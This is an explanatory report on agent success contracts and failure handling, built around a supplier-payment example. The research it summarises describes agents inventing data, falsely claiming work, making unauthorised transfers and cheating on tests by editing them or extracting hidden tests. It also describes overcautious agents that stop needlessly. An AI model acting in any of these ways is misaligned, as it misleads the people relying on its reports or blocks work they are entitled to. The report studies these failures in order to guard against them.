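Kaynar and colleagues also tested two changes to the agent itself. One added an "honesty prompt", a short instruction to report unavailable data and never invent a value. The other removed the agent's written reasoning, so that it chose its actions directly.

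| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Fabricated with partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Without written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| With honesty prompt | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| With monitor, but no drift check | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| With full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Removing written reasoning left the share of correct answers almost unchanged but increased fabrication for every model. Kaynar and colleagues suggest that reasoning gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. If so, an agent whose developers shorten its reasoning to save money may give just as many correct answers but report fewer of its failures.

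The honesty prompt helped most when the tool had reported an error. When the agent was denied access to a file, the prompt cut fabrication from 15% to 6%. It did not help when the data were partial, because an agent that believes its data are complete has nothing to disclose. The status line from the first experiment would probably have the same weakness, since an agent that had received 100 of the 140 invoices could write "retrieval_status: OK" without knowing that any were missing.

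The full monitor performed best overall, but it did not act in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data, because no error triggered its review. The code checks also miss this fault when nothing in the data shows that rows are missing. If the supplier agent added 100 invoices to get €290,000, the recalculation would use the same 100 invoices and get the same total. A monitor with access only to the data the agent received can check the agent's arithmetic but not whether the list is complete.

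The monitor also added overhead, with an average of 6.4 model calls per run compared with the agent's 11 steps. With Haiku, fabrication fell by 6.9 points, but the share of correct answers fell by 5.7 points. The recalculation check rejected some correct answers because it misinterpreted the task. The monitoring model was also stronger than any of the agents, so some of the improvement may have come from its advice rather than from the checks.

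In a further test, Kaynar and colleagues let agents repair the fault themselves. For the 24 tasks with denied access, the researchers removed their software's block on changing file permissions. DeepSeek's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from zero to 4.2%. A capable agent can therefore overcome many failures if it has enough authority, but the contract should specify whether to allow this.

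### Unsignalled failures in commercial services

The two main experiments created their own faults, so they can't show how often real services fail this way. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent slightly wrong requests to live commercial services from 27 vendors. One service searches for people by job title and company size. A request for the title "vp" returned 28,417 people, while "vice_president" returned none and no error. When the request gave the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200", the service ignored the size limit and returned 160,884 people.

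The ignored limit is the more dangerous failure. An empty result might look suspicious, but a large set of plausible records gives the agent little reason to check whether the service applied the limit.

Li and colleagues could predict these failures from how a service publishes its rules. Some rules appear in the schema, the machine-readable description of a valid request, while others appear only in text written for people. Excluding requests that the service interpreted correctly, all 111 violations of schema rules produced an error. Of 61 violations of text-only rules, 44 failed without an error.

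Twelve models then used some of these services for ordinary tasks. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with no results, the agent told the user that nothing existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One invented answer was that 5 to 7 million engineers work at American companies. Agents tried another search term in 11 of the runs, but none found the accepted term.

Adding the accepted terms to the schema largely solved this problem. For a job-department field whose description gave only one example, all 88 requests failed under the published schema, while none of 89 failed when the schema included the full list of terms. With the list, the models could choose a valid term and software could reject an invalid one.

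Li and colleagues disclose that they are affiliated with Monid, the company whose gateway they used to reach the services. Monid's validation software, rather than the vendors, produced 110 of the 111 errors, so the result is stronger evidence about the value of checking requests than about the quality of the vendors' services. The sample included only inexpensive, read-only services available through that gateway.

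Validation can't catch every change of meaning. One task called for certified pre-owned cars, but the service's description mentioned only "used" and "new", and all 23 requests were for "used" cars. The service returned real cars that matched the requests but not the user's intention.

### Turning unsignalled failures into errors

These results support having software detect an unsignalled failure and turn it into an error before the agent sees the result. Sethi and colleagues propose this as future work. The payload swap by Kaynar and colleagues comes close to testing it, because it replaced misleading data with a denial and changed nothing else. But the researchers already knew which data were faulty, and a firm's software would have to identify them itself.

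For the supplier agent, software between the tools and the agent can make three checks:

| Check | Requirement | Example of a failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The balance is one number, in euros, for the firm's current account | "[REDACTED]" in the balance field |
| Completeness | The number and sum of the invoices match the separate count and control total | 100 invoices instead of 140 |
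| Age | Each value has a data time no more than 15 minutes old | Thursday's balance on Friday morning |

All three are necessary because the list of 100 invoices would pass the schema and age checks, and Thursday's balance would pass the schema check. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, also recommends including a tool's known limitations in the final answer. For instance, a database that covers only one of the firm's offices might return every record it holds and still omit records the manager needs.

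If a check fails, the software should report the problem and also withhold the data. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested this with a search tool after removing the passages that answered each question. With ordinary search results, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-8B abstained on an average of 21% of the unanswerable questions. Adding a low-confidence warning above the irrelevant passages raised that rate only to 24%. Replacing the passages with a short explanation that the search had found nothing reliable raised it to 76%. When the explanation also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown", the rate rose to 89%.

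Newer models responded differently. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 abstained on 1.4% of the questions with ordinary results and on 3.2% when the tool explained that it had found nothing. They mostly answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions. An instruction in the system prompt had more effect, but only raised abstention to 17.3%. These results give no reason to supervise stronger models less when a source fails. However, the questions were about public facts, and no model could have learned the firm's Friday balance in training, though the supplier agent might still reuse an old balance from its notes.

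Detecting a failure is also much harder for a search tool than for a bank service. The supplier checks can be exact because the contract defines a valid balance and the database can supply a count and total, but there is no such exact check for whether a search tool's passages contain the answer. The most sensitive detector that Chandradevan and colleagues tried, a model judge, refused at least one search on 61% and 71% of the unanswerable questions in their two sets, but also on 28% and 36% of the answerable ones.

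The contract needs two more clauses:

| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R10. Source checks (new) | Software checks the schema, completeness and age of each result before the agent sees it. If a check fails, the software withholds the data and returns an error that names the source and the reason |
| R11. Status line (new) | The agent begins its response with "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". A response marked FAILED, or one without the line, cannot count as success. The software removes the line before the manager reads the answer |

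R10 also determines when a lookup counts as resolved under R4, which allows an answer only after both lookups have succeeded. If the bank service returned "[REDACTED]" and reported success, the software would record a failed lookup and send the agent an error. If the agent ignored the error, wrote "retrieval_status: OK" and tried to tell the manager that the firm could pay, R4 would still block the answer.

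## Whether to stop or use a substitute source

R4 and R10 keep the agent from answering if the bank service fails on Friday, but the contract doesn't yet cover what the agent should do next. It could retry, get a balance from another source, or stop and ask someone. A contract that fails closed makes the agent halt by default whenever a required source or check is unavailable.

### Why a visible halt is easier to repair

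Failing closed resembles an older computer security principle, fail-safe defaults, which E. Glaser suggested in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses access to data unless a rule explicitly grants it. If a programmer forgets to add someone to the list of permitted users, that person complains and the programmer corrects the list. If the system admits everyone except the people on a list of exclusions, a missing name lets the wrong person in, and nobody may ever notice the mistake during normal use.

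A substitute for a failed source can go unnoticed in the same way. If the agent stops, the manager knows within minutes that there is no answer and can phone the bank. If it uses Thursday's balance of €455,000 without saying so, the manager gets a "yes" that looks like any other and may discover the error only when a payment fails.

The agent must also stop before any irreversible step. In one task from *AgentAbstain*, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. In another, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification tool was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers. A firm that wants its agent to fail closed needs software that blocks the transfer, because the agent may notice the problem and still go ahead.

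### When an old answer is better than none

Stopping has drawbacks too. Many faults soon pass, so an agent that gives up after one timeout will sometimes interrupt people unnecessarily. If each retry has an independent 50% chance of working, as with the temporary faults Kaynar and colleagues describe, three retries will clear the fault 87.5% of the time. A firm would need its own logs to know the rate for its bank service.

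*HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) describes stale-if-error, a setting that lets a web cache return an expired copy instead of an error when a server fails. In the document's example, a copy is fresh for 600 seconds and usable for another 1,200 seconds if the server fails. If the cache tries to refresh the copy after 900 seconds and gets a server error, it can return the old copy, but once the copy is more than 1,800 seconds old, the cache must pass on the error.

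The setting improves availability without hiding the fault, because the old copy should carry its age and a warning. The server or the software making the request also sets the limit in advance. An agent using Thursday's balance on its own initiative would have neither safeguard. But a label protects the manager only if someone notices it, and Zhi and colleagues found that age fields often failed to stop an agent from acting on a very old result.

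The cloud provider Amazon Web Services also recommends planning for failures before an agent goes into use. Its guide *AGENTOPS01-BP01 Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria* recommends that teams document what the agent does when a tool is unavailable or the agent can't give a confident answer. The options include offering a reduced service and escalating to a person. The guide gives no rule for choosing between them, so the contract's author has to supply one.

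### How well agents judge when to stop

The contract could leave this choice to the agent if agents made it well. *AgentAbstain* tests this with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs by a single change to the request, the data or the tools, which gives the agent a reason not to finish. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

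A correct stop can be either a refusal or a question to the user, and the supplier contract records the two separately. A model judge reads the agent's final message. When the task would change something, code also checks whether the agent made the change.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models completed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but stopped correctly on only 59.1% of the others.

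The next table shows how often the models stopped correctly for each kind of problem. It counts only pairs in which the model completed the ordinary version. Each average is the mean of the 17 models' published results.

| Reason to stop | Example | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient tools | The tools can read a file format but not write it | 78% | 46–100% |
| Tool failure | A necessary tool always returns an error | 76% | 31–100% |
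| Risk found during the run | A file turns out to be confidential | 72% | 49–92% |
| Missing detail | The request doesn't say which patient's record to send | 63% | 37–76% |
| High stakes | The user asks to post salary details to a company channel | 52% | 10–78% |
| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 48% | 22–67% |
| Conflicting constraints | The user asks for records that are both resolved and unresolved | 37% | 16–76% |
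| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 32% | 17–53% |

Agents did comparatively well when a necessary tool failed, although DeepSeek V3.2 stopped in only 31% of these cases, while GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 stopped in all of them. Agents did worst with conflicting evidence, which is a concern when using a substitute because a second source often disagrees with the first. If the bank service came back after the agent had read the firm's ledger, the agent might choose one of the two balances without mentioning the other.

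Failure to notice the problem explains only some of these errors. The researchers traced 1,637 runs in which the problem could appear only after the agent began using its tools. In 74% of the runs where the agent failed to stop, it had already received the result that revealed the problem.

Higher stakes did not make agents more cautious overall. On tasks where they should have stopped, they refused or asked a question in 63.0% of responses when the task would change something and 62.0% when it only asked for information. GPT-5.5's results on these tasks also differed across three runs 16.2% of the time, and Kimi K2.5's differed 37.3% of the time.

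These models are no longer the newest, and the main results come from one run per task. Even so, a firm has little reason to let the agent decide whether a missing bank balance matters.

### Naming permitted substitutes in advance

*AgentAbstain* expects an agent to stop when a tool fails only if no safe workaround exists. If the tool for forwarding emails is broken but the agent can read the message and send it as a new one, it should do so. Kaynar and colleagues' tasks all had a workaround, and a correct answer reached that way counted as success. An agent therefore needs to know which alternatives are acceptable before it can tell whether to keep looking or stop.

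Agents can misjudge whether to stop or use a substitute source. In a task about a student's financial aid, researchers removed the tool for reading the application. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash called other tools and reported their conclusions as if they had read the application. Gemini claimed to have reviewed the application details, but the tool it used returned only data about exemptions.

Disclosing the substitution doesn't necessarily make it acceptable. In another task, an agent told the user that the required word-counting tool was missing but completed the later steps without it, which the researchers counted as a failure. A user who only wanted a rough length might have accepted an estimate. The researchers present their rules as defaults and note that an organisation's own policies often set the boundary in practice.

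The supplier contract should therefore list the substitutes it allows for each source. Suppose the firm has four possible replacements for the bank service:

| Substitute | What could go wrong | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's backup connection | It may also be down | Yes |
| The balance on the bank's website, read by the treasurer | The treasurer may mistype it | Yes |
| Thursday's stored balance | Money may have left the account overnight | Depends on the cost of waiting |
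| The firm's own ledger | Staff may not have entered every payment | No |

The first two options give the current balance from the bank by another route. Thursday's balance and the ledger are different evidence, so the agent could copy either one correctly and still give the wrong answer. A substitute for the payables database would raise the same problem, and the contract doesn't allow one.

### The chance of error at which to stop

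To decide whether to permit Thursday's balance, the firm can compare the expected cost of using it with the cost of stopping. Let p be the chance that the substitute leads to a wrong answer, L the cost of that answer, and S the cost of stopping. The agent should continue only if:

p × L < S, or p < S/L

Suppose a wrong "yes" costs the firm €20,000 and asking the treasurer costs €50 in working time. The threshold is then €50/€20,000 = 0.25%, and the agent should stop if the chance of error is higher. If stopping also causes a delay that costs €1,950, S rises to €2,000 and the threshold to 10%.

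With Thursday's balance, the firm appears to have €455,000 − €405,000 − €20,000 = €30,000 more than it needs. The "yes" will be wrong if net withdrawals overnight exceeded €30,000. Suppose this happened on 5 of the last 250 nights, or 2%. The expected cost of using the old balance is then 0.02 × €20,000 = €400. That is more than the €50 cost of asking the treasurer, so the agent should stop. If the delay makes stopping cost €2,000, the agent should continue.

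On this Friday, continuing would give the wrong answer because €43,000 left the account overnight. The rule reduces the average cost over many decisions, but a firm that lets the agent use the old balance accepts an occasional €20,000 loss.

Pattern recognition researchers studied this problem decades before AI agents existed. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived the best rule for deciding when a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, should decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes the cost version of the rule, in which the classifier should decline when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of declining. If every error costs the same, the classifier should answer only when its most likely category has a probability of at least 1 − S/L, which is 99.75% with the €50 cost.

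*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule may fail to give the best balance between wrong answers and refusals when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each category and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

The supplier contract may also need two thresholds, but here because its two possible errors have different costs. Suppose a wrong "no" costs only €500, because the manager spends time looking for money the firm already has. The threshold for a "no" based on the substitute would then be €50/€500 = 10%, compared with 0.25% for a "yes".

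A probability as low as 0.25% is very hard to verify. If the firm tested the old balance on ordinary mornings, it would need about 1,200 independent tests without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.25%, which would take nearly five years at 250 working days a year. For the 10% threshold, 29 tests without an error would be enough.

Even a long record could be misleading, because the mornings when the bank service fails may be unusual. For example, a large overnight batch of payments might overload the service and also make Thursday's balance wrong. If the firm used data from ordinary nights, it would underestimate the risk. When asking someone takes little effort and nobody can show that the substitute is reliable enough, the contract should require the agent to stop.

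### What to include in an escalation

Stopping is useful only if it leads someone to act. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs that called for stopping, the agent held back but never clearly refused or asked a question, so the user didn't know a decision was needed. In another 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed it hadn't.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave a more useful response in a task about disaster-relief supplies. The instructions required a verification tool that the researchers had removed. Opus named the missing tool and offered the user three ways to proceed.

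The supplier agent's message should be just as specific. "Bank service unavailable. Continue?" would force the treasurer to guess what continuing involved. A better message would contain:

| Part | Message to the treasurer at 09:04 |
|---|---|
| Missing item | The balance of the firm's current account |
| What the agent tried | It queried the bank service at 09:00, 09:01 and 09:03, and each query timed out. The backup connection is also down |
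| What remains valid | At 09:00, there were 140 unpaid invoices due today, totalling €405,000. The separate count and total match |
| Decision needed | Enter the balance from the bank's website and the time you read it, or tell the manager to wait for the bank service |
| Deadline | 10:30 |
| If nobody answers | The manager will receive "No answer: bank balance unavailable" at 10:30. The agent will not use an older balance |

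The message leaves out Thursday's €455,000, because a treasurer in a hurry might simply confirm it. It gives the time of the invoice total because R8 allows the agent to use that total only until 09:15. If the treasurer replies later, the software must read the invoices again.

The last row prevents anyone from treating silence as approval and lets the treasurer judge how urgent the message is. If a missed deadline would cost the firm €1,950, the message should include that cost and name a second person to contact.

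### Needless requests and approval fatigue

An agent that asks for help too often can make escalation less effective, because people who receive many requests tend to approve them without reading them properly. This approval fatigue would weaken the supplier contract because the treasurer's check is supposed to be more reliable than the substitute.

The stopping rule can include this risk. If the treasurer gives a wrong answer with probability q, stopping costs S + qL, and the agent should continue only if p < S/L + q. With a 1% chance that the treasurer is wrong, the threshold rises from 0.25% to 1.25%, so the agent should stop to ask in fewer cases.

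*AgentAbstain* shows that an instruction to be careful can easily lead models to make needless requests. The researchers added a strict instruction for three models to check each request and to refuse or ask if any check failed. It also barred them from replacing a required tool with another.

| Model | Instruction | Completed when it should | Stopped when it should | Stopped needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
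| Gemini 3 Flash | Ordinary | 91.7% | 44.0% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Strict | 84.7% | 75.1% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ordinary | 86.9% | 43.0% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Strict | 87.6% | 67.0% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Ordinary | 76.1% | 79.0% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Strict | 56.4% | 92.9% | 40.7% |

The strict instruction helped the two models that had stopped too rarely, but Opus was already cautious, and the share of pairs it passed fell from 59.1% to 51.2%. Even a milder sentence that only permitted Opus to ask or decline raised its needless stops to 29.1%. The strict instruction may also work less well elsewhere, because the researchers wrote it knowing the test's scenarios.

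The researchers calculated d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes tasks it should complete from those it should not. It compares the rate of correct stops with the rate of needless ones, so a model can't improve its score just by stopping more often. With the strict instruction, d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90 for Gemini and from 1.32 to 1.80 for DeepSeek. For Opus it hardly changed, from 1.73 to 1.77, which means that Opus had mostly become more willing to stop rather than better at recognising when it should.

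Suppose the supplier agent runs on 250 mornings a year and the bank service fails on five of them. At Opus's ordinary rate, the agent would also stop needlessly on 18.8% of the other 245 mornings. That would add 46 requests, so about nine in ten requests would be unnecessary. The strict instruction would raise the number of needless requests to about 100. The real figures could be much lower, because checking a balance is simpler than many of the test tasks. *AgentAbstain* didn't measure how people respond to repeated requests, so it can't show when a treasurer would stop reading them.

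Software can avoid most of these requests by contacting the treasurer only after a source check has failed, the permitted retries have run out and the backup connection is unavailable. The firm can also count the requests the treasurer finds unnecessary and correct the rules that triggered them.

In the supplier example, the manager can wait until the afternoon without a loss, so stopping costs only €50 and the contract doesn't permit Thursday's balance. A firm that faced the €1,950 delay could permit it, but would need exceptions to R3, R4 and R8 and a separate label so that nobody mistook the result for an ordinary success. This contract needs only two new clauses:

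| Clause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| R12. Substitutes (new) | After two failed retries within three minutes, the balance may come from the bank's backup connection or from the treasurer's reading of the bank's website. Both count as the bank service under R3, and the balance must pass the other checks. If the treasurer supplies it, the software reads the invoice list before and after and requires the two lists to match, instead of reading the balance twice. The contract permits no other substitute |
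| R13. Escalation (new) | If only the treasurer can supply the balance, the software sends a message with the six parts above and records the run as escalated. A reply starts a new run. If nobody replies by the deadline, the software records an abstention and tells the manager |

Starting a new run means the wait for the treasurer doesn't count against the agent's ten-minute budget. If the treasurer enters €412,000 at 09:20, the software reads the invoices again, and the agent can answer "no, €13,000 short" while the bank service is still down.

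## What a passed check leaves unproved

If the supplier agent satisfies every clause from R1 to R13, the software records a success, but the manager may still have the wrong answer. The check may contain a mistake, the agent may have worked towards passing it instead of getting the answer right, or the contract may omit something the manager needs. Most of the evidence on these problems comes from programming, where developers have long used automated tests to decide whether work is finished.

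### Checks that reject good work and accept bad work

SWE-bench, a widely used test of coding agents, gives an agent a real software project and a description of a problem that the project's developers have since fixed. The agent submits a code change, which passes if it satisfies hidden tests taken from the developers' fix. People who build such benchmarks confirm that the tests fail on the original code and pass on the developers' fix. This proves that an agent can pass, but not that every correct change will pass or that every wrong one will fail.

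OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example of tests rejecting a correct solution. The tests for one problem load a function called "get_annotation", but that name isn't in the problem description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails.

OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had already screened for unfair tests. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way that the description didn't state, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the description didn't specify. OpenAI chose these problems because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole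 benchmark. Even if the other 362 problems had no flaws, about 16% of the 500 would be faulty.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. For *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automated filter to select 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. An agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731), and a separate review by engineers found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI summarises these results as about 30%.

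The best pass rate on these tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed at least a third of those. Some of their tests may have been too weak to catch an incomplete fix. A model can also pass an unfair test because the answer was in its training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included a detail from the project's later release notes.

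In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write plausible but incorrect patches, found the ones that the SWE-bench Verified tests accepted, and added tests to reject them. Thirty leading agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and the stronger tests rejected 19.8% of them. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one problem, the original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that would fail with a numeric one.

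A wrong patch that passes is enough to show that a test is weak. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a failed patch doesn't by itself show that a test is unfair, because the patch may be wrong. They asked two model judges whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass the tests. The judges flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. On tasks whose quality was already known, they flagged 89% of the unfair ones and 4% of the sound ones.

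Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, and 61% of 2,186 previously failing patches passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can also weaken it. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the previously failing patches passed.

In a March study, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found far fewer wrong rejections. It asked maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, to review failed patches for 27 SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have accepted a failed patch for only one problem. Because the sample was so small, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The maintainers may also have rejected patches that worked but were badly written, which Aggarwal and Hu would count as correct.

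### How to sample for both errors

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured both errors in SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents. They counted a wrong rejection only if an agent wrote a different fix that followed the description but failed the tests. They counted a wrong acceptance only if two models judged the patch incorrect and a script showed that the patch broke something that had worked before.

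By this standard, 55% of 2,001 tasks had checks that rejected a reasonable fix. Of the 1,854 distinct patches that passed on a set of audited tasks, 26.1% were wrong. However, language models decided which alternative fixes were reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 45 of the requirements the models had flagged as unfair, without seeing the verdicts, and both agreed on 33 of them.

In a sample of the original tasks, tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. At every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of the patches that passed were wrong. An auditor should therefore look for wrong rejections first among cases that always fail, and for wrong acceptances among passes on easy and hard tasks alike.

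The supplier firm should also sample accepted and rejected answers separately. Suppose the software accepts 230 answers in a year and rejects 20. A random sample of 25 would contain only about two rejections, too few to reveal much. The firm could instead review all 20 rejections and 30 of the acceptances. If it found three wrong answers among the 30, it could estimate that about 23 of the year's accepted answers were wrong. If it found none, it could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 10%.

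The reviewer needs evidence that the original check did not use, such as a corrected bank statement or a supplier's complaint about a missing payment. Otherwise, the review may repeat the check's mistake.

The best remedy for a wrong rejection is often to tell the agent what the check requires. When Zhang and colleagues added missing requirements to the task descriptions, the small model solved each repaired task an average of 2.1 more times in eight attempts. In one case, one added sentence raised its successes from zero to seven. Finding such gaps can be cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to audit 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for less than $15.

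### When the agent works towards the check

Even a sound check can become less informative once an agent tries to pass it. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when a government relies on it to control the economy. This became known as Goodhart's law, and people now apply it to any measure that becomes a target. A passed test is good evidence of working code when writing working code is the usual way to pass. If an agent finds another way to pass, it can score higher without doing better work.

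In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents cheat to pass tests. They altered the tests to contradict the written task, and told the agents to follow the task and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent could pass only by violating the task, so its pass rate was its cheating rate.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench problems when one expected value was wrong, and on 54% when the tests contradicted one another. On shorter programming puzzles with one wrong value, it cheated on only 2.9%. On puzzles with contradictory tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate to 1%, from more than 85% under loose instructions, but OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time under the strictest ones.

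Reward hacking rates on impossible tasks show what agents do when honest work can't succeed, so they don't describe ordinary tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) used tasks that agents could complete honestly and found rates from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

More recent models still cheat in some conditions. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and instructions that forbade the only way to pass it. Agents running on GPT-5.6-luna and working alone broke the rule 7% of the time. When Vaid told lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 broke the rule, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. A success contract could have the same effect, because the agent learns from it what the checker will accept.

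Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% also cheated. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the team's record still cheated. The supplier agent should therefore not learn from a log of earlier runs unless somebody has removed the bad ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never broke the rule, even after seeing an accepted cheat, so not all current models have this problem.

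A faulty check can also affect an agent's training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on audited and original task sets of equal size and difficulty. The models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 percentage points higher on two benchmarks. Adding tests that caught about a quarter of the wrong acceptances made no detectable difference, so the gain came mainly from removing tasks whose tests rejected correct work.

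### One model with three scores

How an evaluator treats cheating can change a result dramatically. In a June post on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

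| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs of the same model. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measure of the model's ability. If the model could have solved some of the tasks honestly, counting its cheating as failure underestimates what it can do. If METR missed some of the cheating, 11.3 hours may be too high. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both judgments but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

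For someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, cheating should usually count as failure, because that person wants the work done rather than a high score. Even then, the agent's time horizon at 50% success wouldn't show how long it can safely work alone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) notes that the time a human needs for a task measures its complexity, and that a 50% success rate is too low for many uses.

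### Hidden checks, read-only contracts and a way to object

One response is to hide the check. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the ordinary problems. Hiding tests works only if the agent can't find them, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting information about a hidden test suite. Hiding tests also makes them more likely to reject correct work if they contain requirements the agent has never seen.

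The contract should therefore state every requirement but leave out the answers that the checker uses. The supplier agent needs to be told about the €20,000 reserve but not the control total for the invoices, which R10's error message shouldn't reveal either. If the message showed that the agent had received €290,000 of €405,000, the agent could report the second figure without reading the missing invoices.

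A read-only contract, like Anthropic's locked feature list, prevents the agent from changing the conditions. In *ImpossibleBench*, making the tests read-only preserved the agents' performance on ordinary problems. It was particularly effective with Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated mainly by editing tests, but less effective with models that had other ways to pass. The agent is already not allowed to edit the supplier contract, but it could still answer dishonestly.

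The agent also needs an acceptable way to report that it can't meet the contract. Zhong and colleagues let agents end a run by flagging the task for a person. On the SWE-bench problems with contradictory tests, this option reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on ordinary problems. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Vaid's agents could also report the faulty test, but many still cheated when told that passing code would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the fault in all 84 cases where it had seen a cheat accepted.

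A model judge may catch some of the cheating that remains. *SpecBench* (2026) cites an earlier study in which model judges detected test gaming better than hidden tests did. But the judges in *ImpossibleBench* caught only 42–65% of the cheating on SWE-bench problems. Some judges accepted an agent's plausible excuse for code that contradicted the task.

### What nobody wrote down

An agent can follow a contract honestly, pass a sound check and still fail to give the requester what they needed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, explain this by comparing an AI system's objective with a commercial contract. Economists regard almost all contracts as incomplete because the parties can't foresee every situation, some terms cost too much to negotiate, and a court couldn't verify others.

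In one example, a robot's designers reward it for carrying boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in its path. The reward doesn't account for the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same instructions would walk around it, because people fill gaps in a contract with social norms, the law and an understanding of what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need some equivalent way to fill those gaps, since better drafting alone can't remove them.

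According to economic research on jobs that an employer can measure only in part, a strong reward for the measurable part encourages workers to neglect the rest, so a weaker reward may produce better work overall. Similarly, a firm that judges an agent only by its pass rate may lose the qualities that no test covers, which is a practical consequence of Goodhart's law.

Unlike the robot, today's language models have learned about many social norms from text, so they can often guess an unstated term, as when Claude Opus saved an ambiguous message instead of sending it. But they can't guess a rule that exists only in one firm, such as the €20,000 reserve.

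METR's March study is the closest evidence on how often work meets a specification but not the need behind it. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for noise in their decisions. Some of those they rejected were badly written, while others broke other parts of the project or didn't solve the problem.

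The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers also accepted only 68% of the original human patches, all of which the projects had adopted. Personal judgment is therefore an imperfect measure of need too. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human developer would, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The result shows that passing the tests was a poor guide to whether maintainers would use the agents' code, but it doesn't show that agents can't write acceptable code.

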